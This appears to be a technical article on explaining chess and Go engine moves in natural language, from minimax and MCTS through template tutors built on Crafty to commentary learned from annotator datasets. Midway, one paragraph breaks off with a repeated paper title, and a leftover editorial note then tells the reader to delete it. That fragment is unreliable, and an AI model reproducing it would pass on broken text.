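# Generating natural-language commentary that explains chess and Go engine moves

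## What an engine computes and what it means to explain its move

Chess and Go engines choose moves by searching possible continuations and evaluating the positions they reach. The strongest engines play far better than any person. Engines output moves, sequences of moves and numbers, and since the early 1980s researchers have built programs that turn this output into sentences. Such a program is an explainer, and the sentences it gives as the reason for a move are a rationale. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) points out that an engine's evaluation shows which move it ranks highest, but not the chess ideas behind the ranking. An explainer has to supply those ideas. To judge a rationale, a reader needs to know how the engine chose its move, and the two main families of engine choose moves in quite different ways.

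### Minimax search

An engine uses an evaluation function to estimate the value of a position without searching further. Chess Programming Wiki's *Evaluation* explains that a perfect evaluation would take only the values loss, draw and win, and that looking one move ahead would then be enough. The mathematician Claude Shannon formulated an evaluation function in 1949. It adds 9 points for each extra queen a side has over its opponent, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each extra doubled, blocked or isolated pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each extra legal move. Programmers refined such hand-written formulas for decades, but Stockfish, the highest-rated chess engine, now uses a neural network instead.

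Minimax search uses this estimate to choose a move. The engine tries each of its moves and each of the opponent's replies, evaluates the positions at the ends of these lines (the leaves of the tree), and picks the move that scores best against the opponent's best reply. It searches to a depth of one ply (one move by one player), then two, then three, until it runs out of time. The principal variation is the sequence of best moves the search finds for both sides.

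The following tree is invented. White can play A or B, and the scores are in pawns from White's side. After A, Black has two replies, which leave White with +0.9 and +1.1. After B, one reply, r, leaves White with +0.2, and every other reply leaves +1.0. Black will pick whatever is worst for White, so:

- value of A = min(0.9, 1.1) = 0.9
- value of B = min(0.2, 1.0, 1.0, …) = 0.2

White plays A because it has the larger value. The engine reports the move A, a score of +0.9, and a principal variation that starts with A and the reply that leaves +0.9. A is better than B because it rules out r, Black's reply to B. Without r, B would have been worth +1.0 and White would have played it. But r never appears on the board or in the principal variation, because both follow A.

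Press and Golubev note that a move's value depends on the continuations it enables and those it prevents, so they ask for a contrastive explanation, an account of why one move is better than a named alternative. An engine can supply material for this if the user sets it to report a second-best line, which here would begin B, r. Stockfish's developers advise against this setting for anyone who wants the strongest move, because the engine then uses computation on lines it will not play. An explainer that receives only the engine's best line therefore has no record of r.

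Practical engines do not search the whole tree either. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish reduced its search. Alpha-beta pruning is safe because it drops only branches that another branch provably beats. Suppose the engine has already found that A is worth +0.9, and the first reply to B it examines, r, shows that B is worth no more than +0.2. The engine then abandons B without evaluating the other replies. Many other cuts rely on rules of thumb that can be wrong. Stockfish's developers say that at a depth of 50 their engine considers about 1.5 moves per ply and discards more than 90% of the moves, so it misses some short mates that a plain minimax search would find sooner. A tidy tree that someone draws up after the game therefore usually differs from the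 one the engine searched.

Chess engines report the score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) or as a number of moves to mate, as python-chess' *UCI engine communication* documents. A score of 100 centipawns used to imply an advantage of one pawn. Stockfish's developers now scale the score so that 100 centipawns means a 50% chance of winning, according to a model they derived from Stockfish's games against itself. Press and Golubev use a formula from the chess site Lichess that converts 75 to 125 centipawns into a win chance of roughly 57 to 61%. Commentary that translates +1.0 as "White is a pawn up" may well be wrong, because material can be level at that score.

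### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues introduced for chess, shogi and Go, uses a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search instead of a hand-written evaluation and alpha-beta search. The network takes a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). The search grows a tree selectively. Each simulation, or playout, starts from the current position, follows moves down the tree and adds a new position at the end. The network evaluates this position, and the search includes the resulting value in the average for every move on the path.

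KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, works along the same lines. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which each playout picks its way. At every step it takes the move *c* with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where *V(c)* is the average value found so far below the move, *P(c)* is the policy's probability for it, and *N(c)* is the number of playouts that have already gone through it. The sum under the root counts the playouts through all the moves available at that point. The second term is a bonus for neglected moves. Other things being equal, a move with nine visits gets a tenth of the bonus of a move with none. In the terms of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, the policy controls the breadth of the tree and the value function its depth. When the search ends, AlphaZero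 in match play makes the move with the most visits.

The invented tree gives a slightly different result here, if its numbers are values on the network's scale and B has nine replies besides r. If all ten replies got equal visits, B's average would be (0.2 + 9 × 1.0) / 10 = 0.92, just below A's 1.0, and r would have little effect. In practice the rule favours replies that are good for Black, so r gets most of the visits. Once it has nine in ten of them, B's average is down to 0.28. How soon this happens depends on the policy. If the network gives r a very low probability, the search can end before r has had enough visits to lower B's average much.

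Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging evaluations, as Monte Carlo tree search does, suits neural networks because individual errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, while minimax carries the biggest error up to the root. But averaging makes moves harder to explain. A minimax search often reveals a single reply that refutes a move, whereas a Monte Carlo score averages many lines, some of which matter only a little.

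KataGo also reports more than a chess engine does. The table's KataGo column comes from Docs.rs' *katago-analysis 0.1.2*, which documents a program that lets other software use KataGo's analysis.

| | Stockfish | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | score in centipawns, or moves to mate | win rate from 0 to 1, and score lead in points |
| Line | principal variation | principal variation for each candidate move |
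| Effort | search depth | visits to each candidate move |
| Judgement before search | none | policy probability of each move |
| Map of the board | none | ownership: who will probably hold each point at the end |

KataGo's list also includes a separate value that determines how the moves are ranked. The sentence "KataGo chose this move because it had the highest win rate" can therefore be false, even though it seems only to restate the output. None of these numbers is the kind of reason a player would give for a move. Stockfish's developers say that their engine does not label moves as blunders or brilliancies, and that websites add such labels based on its output.

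### Plausible, correct and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) applies this distinction, originally made for language-processing systems, to chess. Explanations of moves can also be correct, meaning that their claims about the position and its continuations are true. These claims can be checked in board games, unlike in most fields, because the rules determine which moves are legal and a strong engine can test claims about what happens next.

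An explanation can easily have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose an explainer justifies A by writing that it keeps both of White's bishops. Many players would accept that, and it may be true, but r decided the choice and the explanation has nothing to do with r. Suppose instead the explainer writes that every reply to B except r leaves White comfortably better. That is true of the invented tree, but an alpha-beta search that met r first never searched the other replies, so their scores cannot have affected its choice. A faithful explanation may also have to include an engine's error. If Stockfish prunes away a short mate and plays on as though the king were safe, a faithful account has to say that the search found no threat to the king, and correcting that statement to match the position would make the account less faithful.

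Explanations by human experts pose the same difficulty. Strong players noticed that AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn to h6 against a king that has castled on that side, and they explained that the pawn restricts the king's movement. The pawn does restrict the king, but chess skill alone can't establish whether this has anything to do with the values AlphaZero's network gave those positions.

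Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by whether explanations help people perform better. In their fictional example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though no highlight reflects anything the model did. A chess commentary that was fluent about good moves and muddled about bad ones would help players in the same way. Masters who rate commentary can catch false statements about the board, so their ratings carry some information about correctness but very little about faithfulness.

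Jacovi and Goldberg argue that perfect faithfulness is too much to ask. An explanation approximates the process and loses information, so a critic can always find a place where the two differ. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across models, tasks and kinds of input. In chess, it plainly varies with the position. Press and Golubev leave forced mates out of their test set because the engine's mating line is already the explanation. In a quiet middlegame, a two-sentence rationale stands in for millions of evaluations and will leave out nearly all of them.

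### What a rationale can be faithful to

An engine's decision has several layers, and a rationale can match one and miss another.

The engine's output is the easiest thing for an explanation to match. "The engine gives A +0.9 and B +0.2" is faithful in this sense if the numbers are right. An explainer can copy them from the engine, though they are still worth checking when a language model does the copying. But the scores only show a player how much better the engine rates A than B, not why.

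The statement "B allows r" is faithful to the lines that decided the search, which are a level below the engine's output. To write it, the explainer needs either the search tree or a further search from the position after B. With Monte Carlo tree search, it also needs the visit counts, because a line that received three visits out of a thousand had little effect on the choice.

A full explanation would also cover why the engine gave the leaf positions the values it did, for example why the position after r is worth only +0.2 when the other replies leave +1.0. If the evaluation is a hand-written sum, anyone can print out its terms, but a neural network computes the value through a long chain of arithmetic whose steps have no names. Someone may say that Black's knight has reached a fine square in the position after r. That may be correct, and it may be what a grandmaster would dislike about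 the position, but the network may still have arrived at +0.2 for a different reason.

KataGo's ownership map is a good test of these distinctions because it looks so much like a reason. An explainer can read off it that a move makes the lower left corner White's, and the sentence will be faithful to the output. However, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes an attack on KataGo, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022)

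[Correction: the paragraph above breaks off with a repeated title. Delete it and use the following one in its place.]

KataGo's ownership map is a good test of these distinctions because it looks like a reason for a move. An explainer can read from the map that a move makes the lower left corner White's, and that sentence will be faithful to the output. However, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), which describes an attack on KataGo, the engine does not use its ownership predictions in actual play. They serve to speed up training. Wu's intuition is that they help because a win or loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, while ownership points to the area. The map and the value estimate come from the same network and were trained together, so they may well depend on some of the same internal features. That possible link is worth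 investigating, but it does not prove that the corner led to the move.

### Whose reasons

All this assumes that the stated reasons are the engine's own. Often the explainer is a different program, so its text could be faithful to either of two processes: the search that chose the move or the computation that wrote the text. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss separate text generators that learn from explanations people have written. They write that plausibility dominates in such a system and nothing guarantees faithfulness. A generator of this kind that sees only the position and the move would write the same sentence whether Stockfish, AlphaZero or a random process chose the move.

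Research on chess explanations differs in whose decision is being explained, sometimes without making this clear. Parfenova has language models choose a move and explain it, so the explained decision is the language model's own, and Stockfish is used only to evaluate the move. Press and Golubev have language models explain Stockfish's preferences, and they state that their measure does not test whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. If a language model writes that Stockfish avoided move B for reason r, examining the language model's internals could at best show why it wrote that sentence. Finding out whether r decided the move requires examining Stockfish's search.

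## Commentary from hand-written evaluation terms, 1981 to 2010

Game theory divides chess positions into won, drawn and lost, but commentators also distinguish a drawn position from a balanced one, a decisive advantage from a slight one, and an inaccuracy from a mistake or a blunder. Donald Michie (1981), in *A Theory of Evaluative Comments in Chess with a Note on Minimaxing*, explained these distinctions by assuming that players err. He argued that a function of two numbers can define many of the commentators' terms. The numbers are a position's game-theoretic value, which is the result with perfect play, and its expected utility, which is the average result when fallible players continue from it.

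A small invented model shows how this works. Let *U(p)* be White's expected result from position *p*, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the player to move chooses move *m* with probability *P(m | p)*, and *m* leads to position *p_m*, then

$$U(p) = \sum_m P(m \mid p)\, U(p_m)$$

If both players always found the best move, *U* would equal the game-theoretic value. With fallible players the two can differ, as in these three positions:

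| Position | What can happen | Perfect play | White's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | every reply draws | draw | 0 |
| Q | Black has one drawing reply and finds it 60% of the time; all others lose | draw | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |
| R | White has one winning move and finds it 20% of the time; 60% of the time White draws, and 20% of the time White loses | win | 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0 |

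A commentator would call P drawn. Q is also drawn in theory, but White has an advantage because Black often makes mistakes. R is a theoretical win that most commentators would call balanced.

The two numbers also distinguish kinds of error. Choosing P over Q leaves the theoretical result unchanged but lowers White's expected result by 0.4. A move that turned R into P would give up a theoretical win without lowering White's expected result. White's advantage in Q also depends on the opponent. Against a master who finds the draw 95% of the time, White's expected result is only 0.05. Michie proposed using the same model to choose moves, and thought it easier to justify than minimax. An engine built this way would choose Q over P, whereas a minimax search that searched both to the end would rate them equal.

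### Move labels on chess sites

Chess sites apply part of this idea when they mark a move as a mistake. Chess.com's help page *How are moves classified?* defines expected points on a scale from 0.00 (certain loss) to 1.00 (certain win). The site estimates them from the player's rating and the engine's score, and labels each move by the expected points it loses:

| Label | Expected points lost |
|---|---|
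| Best | 0.00 |
| Excellent | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Good | 0.02 to 0.05 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Mistake | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Blunder | 0.20 to 1.00 |

Chess.com used to set the limits in pawns. A post in the forum thread *Computer Analysis Interface Explained* quotes them as roughly 0.3 for an inaccuracy, 0.9 for a mistake and 2 for a blunder, with adjustments once one side is far ahead. Lichess explains why a fixed number of centipawns is a poor measure: losing 300 in an equal position is a major blunder, but it makes almost no difference when the game is already won or lost. Lichess therefore converts the score *c*, in centipawns, into a winning chance with a formula that simplifies to

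$$\text{Win\%} = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368208\,c}}$$

A move that drops the evaluation from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers the winning chance from 50% to about 25%. A move that drops it from +900 to +600 lowers the chance from about 96% to 90%. Both moves lose three pawns by the engine's count, but if Chess.com's limits applied to this curve, the first would be a blunder and the second an inaccuracy.

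Lichess fitted the curve to games between players rated 2300. Its blog post *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* points out that the curve will therefore underestimate how often grandmasters win classical games from the same evaluation.

These schemes leave out half of Michie's idea. He gave each position two numbers, and the sites compute the second from the first, or from the engine's estimate of it. If the engine scores both P and Q at 0.00, the site assigns them the same expected points for a player of a given rating, so it records no loss when a player picks P over Q. But on the scale from 0 to 1, Q is really worth 0.70 to White and P 0.50, so White loses 0.20 points by choosing P, which is on the border between a mistake and a blunder. Lichess acknowledges the gap when it writes that Stockfish's evaluation can't show players how difficult a move is to find.

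The sites' approach also makes it harder to define which moves deserve praise. Lichess states that good moves do not exist for an engine, because a player can only keep or reduce the winning chances already present. A model of fallible play does allow for good moves, because the expected result in R is an average over the moves White is likely to make, and White raises it by finding the winning one. Chess.com has to add separate rules for such cases. Its help page defines a Brilliant move as a good piece sacrifice that does not leave the player in a bad position, and that the player did not need in order to be completely winning. The site is more generous to newer players about what counts as a sacrifice.

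In *Automated Chess Commentary's Sorry State And Possible Improvements*, the programmer Bram Cohen makes a complaint close to Michie's. He writes that labels based on perfect play would be "insane", because they would often label some dull move the losing blunder in a position no human could have saved. He thinks labels from Stockfish are not much better, since they reflect how a player rated about 3000 would feel against an equal opponent. He proposes a network that takes the position, both ratings and the time on the clock, and predicts the result from human games. That would give P and Q different values. A second network would predict the moves people are likely to play. Together they could support a comment such as "the obvious move fails to a reply that even strong players miss". Cohen admits that neither network would help with positional themes.

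### Reasons from the evaluation function

A hand-written evaluation is an obvious place to look for those themes, because programmers have already named its terms. Hans Berliner and David Ackley took this approach in QBKG, a 1982 backgammon program that produced critical analyses of possible moves. In QBKG, a feature could be present to any degree, whereas discrete rules would put each position into one category or another. Continuous values avoid sudden jumps in the score when the board changes a little, but they provide no natural point at which "slightly better" becomes "much better". Berliner and Ackley also arranged the knowledge in a hierarchy, which lets a program name a broad heading when several small terms under it change together.

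Chess programs of the 1990s were better at finding moves than at giving such reasons. *Automated Chess Tutor* (Sadikov, Možina and colleagues, 2007) recounts the early history of an annual award for the best annotation program, run by the journal of the International Computer Chess Association. Chessmaster 4000 won for 1993 with prose on practically every move, most of it very simple. The next winner, an amateur program called Innovation, was the only entrant, and its weak engine detracted from its interesting comments. Versions of the commercial program Fritz won the remaining awards, up to 1998. Fritz chose well when to comment and which lines to show, and it pointed out traps that the players had avoided, but it explained only tactics. Two members of the jury had predicted that there would be useful annotation programs for players of every strength by the end of the century, but when Sadikov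 and colleagues wrote, nobody had entered the competition since 1998.

Researchers had more success with simple endgames, where they could write exact rules. Herbeck and Barth's 1996 program ran a normal search, then followed the principal variation until it reached a position whose result it could determine from a rule. It gave that rule as the explanation, for example that White wins because the white pawn promotes first with check. The method does not work in the middlegame, because nobody has rules that determine the result there.

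For the whole game, Sadikov and colleagues turned to the evaluation function. Their method works as follows:

1. Search from the move in question and take the principal variation.
2. Evaluate the current position and the position at the end of the line, keeping the value of each term separate.
3. Subtract the first set of values from the second.
4. Write a stock phrase for each term that has changed, however small the change.
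5. Pass these raw comments through rules, many with thresholds of their own, that drop, reword or combine them.

Both positions must be quiet. If one side has just captured a knight and the other is about to recapture, the material count is temporarily wrong and so is any comment based on it.

The invented tree from the previous section can serve as an example. White chose A, worth +0.9, over B, worth +0.2. Suppose the evaluation has four terms, in centipawns from White's side:

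| Term | Now | End of A's line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mobility | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Pawn structure | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| King safety | 10 | 45 | +35 |
| Total | 40 | 90 | +50 |

Without filtering, the comments would cover both mobility and king safety. If a rule drops changes under 20, only king safety is left, and the program uses only the engine's numbers to produce the comment "A makes White's king safer."

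The program can explain a bad move by looking for a weakness that the move creates or an advantage that it gives up. Sadikov and colleagues also planned to compare a bad move with the best one and comment on what the bad move failed to achieve. They described this part as highly experimental.

### The tutor built on Crafty

Sadikov and colleagues built their tutor on Crafty, a strong free chess engine. A plain list of changed terms reads badly, so they added about 25 expert-written rules to refine it. Some rules remove pairs that cancel out, such as when both sides get a rook on an open file. Others interpret a term in context. For example, Crafty's term for a bishop whose own pawns stand on squares of its colour can improve because the pawns have moved or because the bishop has left the board. In the second case, the tutor writes that the bad bishop was exchanged. A third group combines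 terms into ideas that players recognise. If Black has two bishops, and the terms for their position, mobility and a few related matters add up to at least 65 centipawns in Black's favour, the tutor writes that Black has an active bishop pair.

Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, his doctoral thesis, gives an updated account of the system and works through a position from a game between Kasparov and Shirov in 1994. Shirov, playing Black, moved his knight to c5 on move 16. Crafty preferred to move the rook to a7, and scored that move at −0.11, a tiny advantage to Black. The program compared the position on the board with the one at the end of the line it displayed, eleven plies later. These were the main changes:

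| Term | Change in centipawns | Favours | Resulting comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| King tropism (how close the pieces are to the enemy king) | 52 | Black | none |
| Black's bishop pair | 20 | White | Black no longer has the bishop pair |
| Black's pawns on the colour of the bishops | 16 | White | none |
| White's knight outposts | 15 | Black | White no longer has a strong knight |
| Pawn structure | 15 | Black | Black has improved the pawn structure |
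| Activity of both sides' pieces | 14 | Black | Black has improved the activity of the pieces |

The comment on pawns came from a rule with three conditions. Black must have enough pawns on the board, the overall pawn term must have moved far enough in Black's favour, and so must the sum of the terms for Black's own weak, doubled, passed and isolated pawns and pawn pairs. The third condition ensures that Black's own pawns have improved, since the overall term can also move in Black's favour when White's pawns get worse. Here Black's weak pawns account for a change of 12, so the comment is justified.

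A comment can be sound in this way and still support the wrong conclusion. Sadikov and colleagues ran the tutor on a game between Short and Timman in which White could win a pawn with a capture. The tutor recommended the capture, adding that Black would gain the bishop pair and better bishops in return. John Nunn, a grandmaster whose book covers the game, also mentions the active bishops, but as a reason Short was right to decline the pawn.

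The published evidence for the system consists of worked examples like these. Guid wrote in 2010 that the value of the approach was still unproven. He planned to prove it by entering the program for the annotation award.

### Is such commentary faithful by construction?

Sadikov and colleagues suggest that engine programmers can use the tutor to see how their programs "think". This is reasonable because Crafty's evaluation is a weighted sum and the tutor reads its terms directly, so it doesn't have to infer what the engine computed. A sentence such as "the term for Black's weak pawns fell from 12 to 0 along this line" is faithful if the tutor copies the numbers correctly. However, the tutor's finished sentences go beyond reporting these numbers, and the Kasparov–Shirov example shows several ways in which they can mislead.

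The largest change in that example, in king tropism, produced no comment. The term moved by 52 centipawns, more than three times as much as any other term in Black's favour. Guid explains that Black had castled and that a white knight near the king had gone, so a human might write that Black's king was safer. But the term alone does not show that the king had been in danger, and no rule applied. Guid's policy is that no comment is better than a false one. That is sensible if the aim is to be correct, but it can make the commentary less faithful to the engine's evaluation. A reader of the finished text would conclude that Crafty's evaluation favoured the rook move because of Black's pawns and active pieces, and would not learn that king tropism had changed most.

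The comment on active pieces also came from outside Crafty. It was based on two measures of piece activity that Guid's team added to the program, which Crafty did not use in its score. The comment looks exactly like the one about pawns and may well be correct, but it cannot be a reason for Crafty's choice.

Thresholds also affect which reasons the commentary includes. In the earlier version of the same example, Sadikov and colleagues' tutor also wrote that White had improved the bishop. The rule required the bishop's mobility to increase by at least 12, and it increased by exactly 12. In Guid's version, Crafty found a different line after the same rook move, the increase was only 3, and the tutor omitted the comment. Because the evaluation is continuous but a sentence is either present or absent, a change of one centipawn can add or remove a stated reason while hardly affecting the choice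 of move.

One rule in the 2007 system adds the changes in king tropism and king safety, and prints "White has the initiative against black's king" if the absolute value of the sum exceeds 60. In the example, the change was 51 in Black's favour. Because the rule as published ignores the sign, a change of 61 in Black's favour would apparently have produced a comment that White was attacking.

Where the line stops also matters. Guid's program cut the last two plies from Crafty's principal variation before it compared positions, because the end of a line can contain tactical flaws. This may improve the commentary, but the reported terms then describe a different position from the one whose score the search returned. For bad moves, comparing the two ends of even the full line can miss the fault. Sadikov and colleagues describe a pawn move by White that gives Black's knight a strong outpost. Later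 in the line, Black exchanges the knight for a bishop, which breaks up White's bishop pair and doubles White's pawns. The tutor compares only the two ends, so it cites the lost bishop pair and the doubled pawns as the move's faults. A teacher would more likely point to the outpost, which exists only in the middle of the line.

Even without thresholds or shortened lines, the method can miss what decided the search, because it compares the end of a line with the present position. The engine compares moves with each other. Here is the invented example again, this time with the position after B and Black's best reply, r:

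| Term | End of A's line | After B and r | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| Mobility | 35 | 40 | −5 |
| Pawn structure | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| King safety | 45 | 60 | −15 |
| Total | 90 | 20 | +70 |

Suppose White's king is safer after B than after A, but the engine chooses A because B loses a pawn. The sentence "A makes White's king safer" is correct, and king safety did contribute to A's score, but an engine that considered only king safety would have played B. A contrastive version of the template subtracts the terms at the ends of the two lines and produces "B loses a pawn to r." This takes little extra computation if the program has already searched B and kept its line. Sadikov and colleagues used this comparison only for bad moves and left it as an experiment, but it is the part of their design that comes closest to explaining why the engine chose any move.

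Evaluation terms can be difficult to put into words. Crafty has a term that compares the safety of the two kings, but Guid notes that it would sound absurd to say that White had improved his king's safety relative to Black's. Players want to know whether there is an attack. To tell them, the commentary program must combine several terms into an assessment that Crafty does not compute.

### Concepts the evaluation lacks

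Some ideas that players use can't be expressed in the engine's evaluation terms, even by combining them. *Learning Positional Features for Annotating Chess Games* (Guid, Mozina and colleagues, 2008) uses the bad bishop as its example. Traditionally, a bishop is bad when its own side's pawns stand on squares of its colour, restrict its movement and leave the squares in front of them undefended. Central pawns matter most.

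Crafty has terms for the number of pawns on the bishop's colour, the bishop's square and the number of squares it attacks. Guid's thesis shows why these terms are not enough to identify a bad bishop. In a textbook position with a bad black bishop, he moves two central pawns to squares of the same colour at the side of the board and places a rook so that the bishop attacks one fewer square. The bishop is clearly no longer bad, but Crafty's terms rate it slightly worse than before because they count every pawn on its colour equally.

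A chess master and a woman grandmaster first tried to define a bad bishop by setting limits on Crafty's evaluation terms. They then judged 200 middlegame positions and found 80 bad bishops and 120 that were not bad. Their rules agreed with their own judgements in 59% of the positions, while always answering "not bad" would have scored 60%. The comparison is a little unfair to the rules, because the researchers had deliberately included many positions that the rules called bad, but the rules were clearly useless for commentary. Standard machine-learning methods using the same terms reached 71 to 80%.

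Guid and colleagues then used argument-based machine learning, in which experts explain individual examples instead of writing general rules. The program learns a set of rules, finds a position that they misclassify and presents it to the experts. The experts may give a reason, define a new feature or change their verdict, and the program learns again. If a reason is too broad, the program shows them a counter-example. For example, an expert explained that a bishop was bad because it had access to only one square. The program found a similar position in which the bishop was not bad. The expert saw that this bishop had no obstructive pawns in front of it, so he added the presence of such pawns to his reason.

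The process took 14 rounds and produced six new features. The most useful ones weight each pawn by its square. In one position, for example, pawns on e6, d5 and a6 stand in front of a black bishop and count 16, 24 and 2, for a total of 42. The results changed as follows:

| Method | Accuracy with Crafty's terms | Accuracy with the new features | Precision with the new features |
|---|---|---|---|
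| Experts' rules | 59% | – | – |
| Decision trees | 71% | 85% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 89% | 91% |
| Rule learning | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Rule learning with arguments | – | 94% | 96% |

Precision is the share of bishops called bad that the experts also called bad. It matters more than accuracy here because a program can omit doubtful comments. Most of the improvement came from the new features, which added 18 points to ordinary rule learning, while the arguments added only 3 more. The final figures are probably too high for new positions, because the experts invented the features while looking at errors in these same 200 positions, and cross-validation on those positions cannot correct for that. The same experts also supplied the judgments used as correct answers.

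The learned rules can state why a bishop is bad, for instance that pawns of its own colour stand ahead of it and that the pawns of both sides limit its movement. These comments are more correct, but they correspond less closely to the engine's evaluation than anything in the original tutor, because Crafty has no evaluation term for a bad bishop. In the textbook position, Black could free the bishop by advancing a pawn from e6 to e5 if one of White's knights stood elsewhere. Guid explains that Crafty's existing terms would help it find this move, because their values improve a few plies later. A commentator would write that Black plays the move to free the bad bishop, but Crafty would play it because of several small terms, none of which can distinguish a bad bishop from a good one.

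Later programs separate the commentary from the engine even more openly. ChessBase's *Position tutor* (2006) introduces a feature of Fritz9 that followed an "Explain all moves" function in Fritz5, released in 1997. ChessBase describes it as a tool, mainly for newcomers, that points out features of a position in words, without a numerical score. It runs on its own chess engine, so if a player analyses a game with another engine, the words and the recommended move come from different evaluations. Template commentary on Stockfish's moves now needs a second evaluation of this kind, because Stockfish no longer has hand-written terms.

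The open-source project chesslablab also writes sentences from its own list of features. One sample lists, among other things, a decisive material advantage for White, the bishop pair and slightly better control of the centre, and concludes that five evaluation features favour White. This count weights the bishop pair and the decisive material advantage equally, which no serious engine would do. The project's documentation calls the method "abductive reasoning", meaning inference from an observation to a likely explanation. This term is more accurate than saying the program reports the engine's thinking, because it finds features that could justify a move but has no record of whether any of them led an engine to play it.

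## Commentary learned from human annotators, 2015 to 2022

Template commentary needs an evaluation function whose terms a player can understand. By 2015, most strong programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, used evaluation functions that machine learning had built from combinations of pieces, and these were hard to put into words. However, shogi had plenty of human commentary, because professional players and writers explain important matches online for fans. *Learning a Game Commentary Generator with Grounded Move Expressions* (Kameko, Mori and Tsuruoka, 2015) describes a program trained on these comments to write new ones. Researchers in chess later took the same approach, treating commentary as text generation, in which a program receives a position and a move and learns to produce what a person would write about them.

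Kameko and colleagues first had to work out which position each comment was about. A comment on Black's rook move may describe what White would have done if Black had played something else, so the moves it mentions never occur in the game. Their program lists the trees of legal moves that a comment could describe, and uses the shogi engine Gekisashi to choose between them. For each move *m* in a tree *t*, it measures *E(m)*, the change in Gekisashi's evaluation after that move, and calculates

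$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{m \in t} E(m) - \max_{m \in t} E(m) + \text{penalties}$$

The formula penalizes branches and passed turns, and the program picks the tree with the lowest score. The formula leaves out the largest change in evaluation because commentators discuss bad moves but usually go on to show the right move, not a second bad one. Suppose the moves in one tree change the evaluation by 20, 400 and 30, and those in another by 300, 400 and 30. Before penalties the scores are 50 and 330, so the program picks the first tree. The researchers checked 100 positions for which the program had found at least one tree, and it had chosen the right one in 79.

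A neural network predicts which words should appear in a comment, using features from Gekisashi's evaluation, such as the positions of the pieces and the relations between them. A language model then builds a sentence around those words. The project's web page, *Automated Game Commentary Generator*, gives an example for the pawn move P-4f. The network scored "reclining" at 0.99 and "silver" at 0.98, and the program wrote that Black can play P-4f and aim for the reclining-silver strategy. The comment then breaks off at "but…".

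The word network uses the same inputs as the engine but learned its weights separately. Gekisashi's weights reflect how much a feature matters for winning, while the network's weights reflect which words commentators use when the feature is present. The comment about the reclining silver may well be correct, but it isn't evidence of why Gekisashi would choose the move.

Mori, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *A Japanese Chess Commentary Corpus*, collected 742,286 sentences of shogi commentary from 6,514 matches and linked each sentence to a position. They labelled 2,508 of the sentences by hand for 21 kinds of expression, including strategies, castles (defensive formations), players' names and thinking times. Separate labels mark evaluations of a move, such as "good move", of the whole position, and of a single aspect, such as "gaining pieces". No label connects an evaluation to its reason,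 so if a commentator calls a move good because it gains a piece, the labels record both phrases but not the link between them.

### Players' comments on their own games

Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, built the dataset that most later chess work has used. They collected 298,008 moves with comments, from 11,578 games on the site gameknot.com, where players annotate their own games. The comments average about 20 words. Two annotators sorted 1,000 of them into six categories, and the researchers used these to train classifiers for the rest:

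| Category | Share of comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move description | 31.4% | "An attack on the queen" |
| Move quality | 8.0% | "A rook blunder." |
| Comparison | 3.7% | "At this stage I figured I better move my knight." |
| Planning or rationale | 31.2% | "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5 and prevent Bb5." |
| State of the game | 12.6% | "Somehow, the game I should have lost turned around in my favor." |
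| General remarks | 29.9% | "Protect Calvin, Hobbs" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a comment can belong to several categories. They are also approximate, because the planning classifier was right on only 65% of the comments held back to test it, and the researchers identified comparisons using rules such as looking for the word "better".

Jhamtani and colleagues trained their model on only the first three categories because they judged the other three too varied for a model to reproduce. This excluded the category in which players say why they made a move. Some reasons remain in the training data, since a description such as "An attack on the queen" often implies one. But these are players' reasons for their own moves, and most moves in the dataset were not chosen by an engine.

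The model receives three groups of inputs:

- **Move:** which piece moved, from where to where, what it captured, and whether the move was castling or gave check.
- **Threats:** which enemy pieces attacked the moved piece before and after the move, and which pieces it now attacks.
- **Score:** Stockfish's evaluation before and after the move, and how far each side's pawns have advanced on average.

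The first part of the model turns each input into a list of numbers and combines it with the others. The second part writes the comment one word at a time. Before each word, it decides how much weight to give each input. If *g_i* is the list of numbers for input *i*, *h* describes the state of the sentence so far, and *W* is a table of learned values, the weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(g_i \cdot W h)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j \cdot W h)}$$

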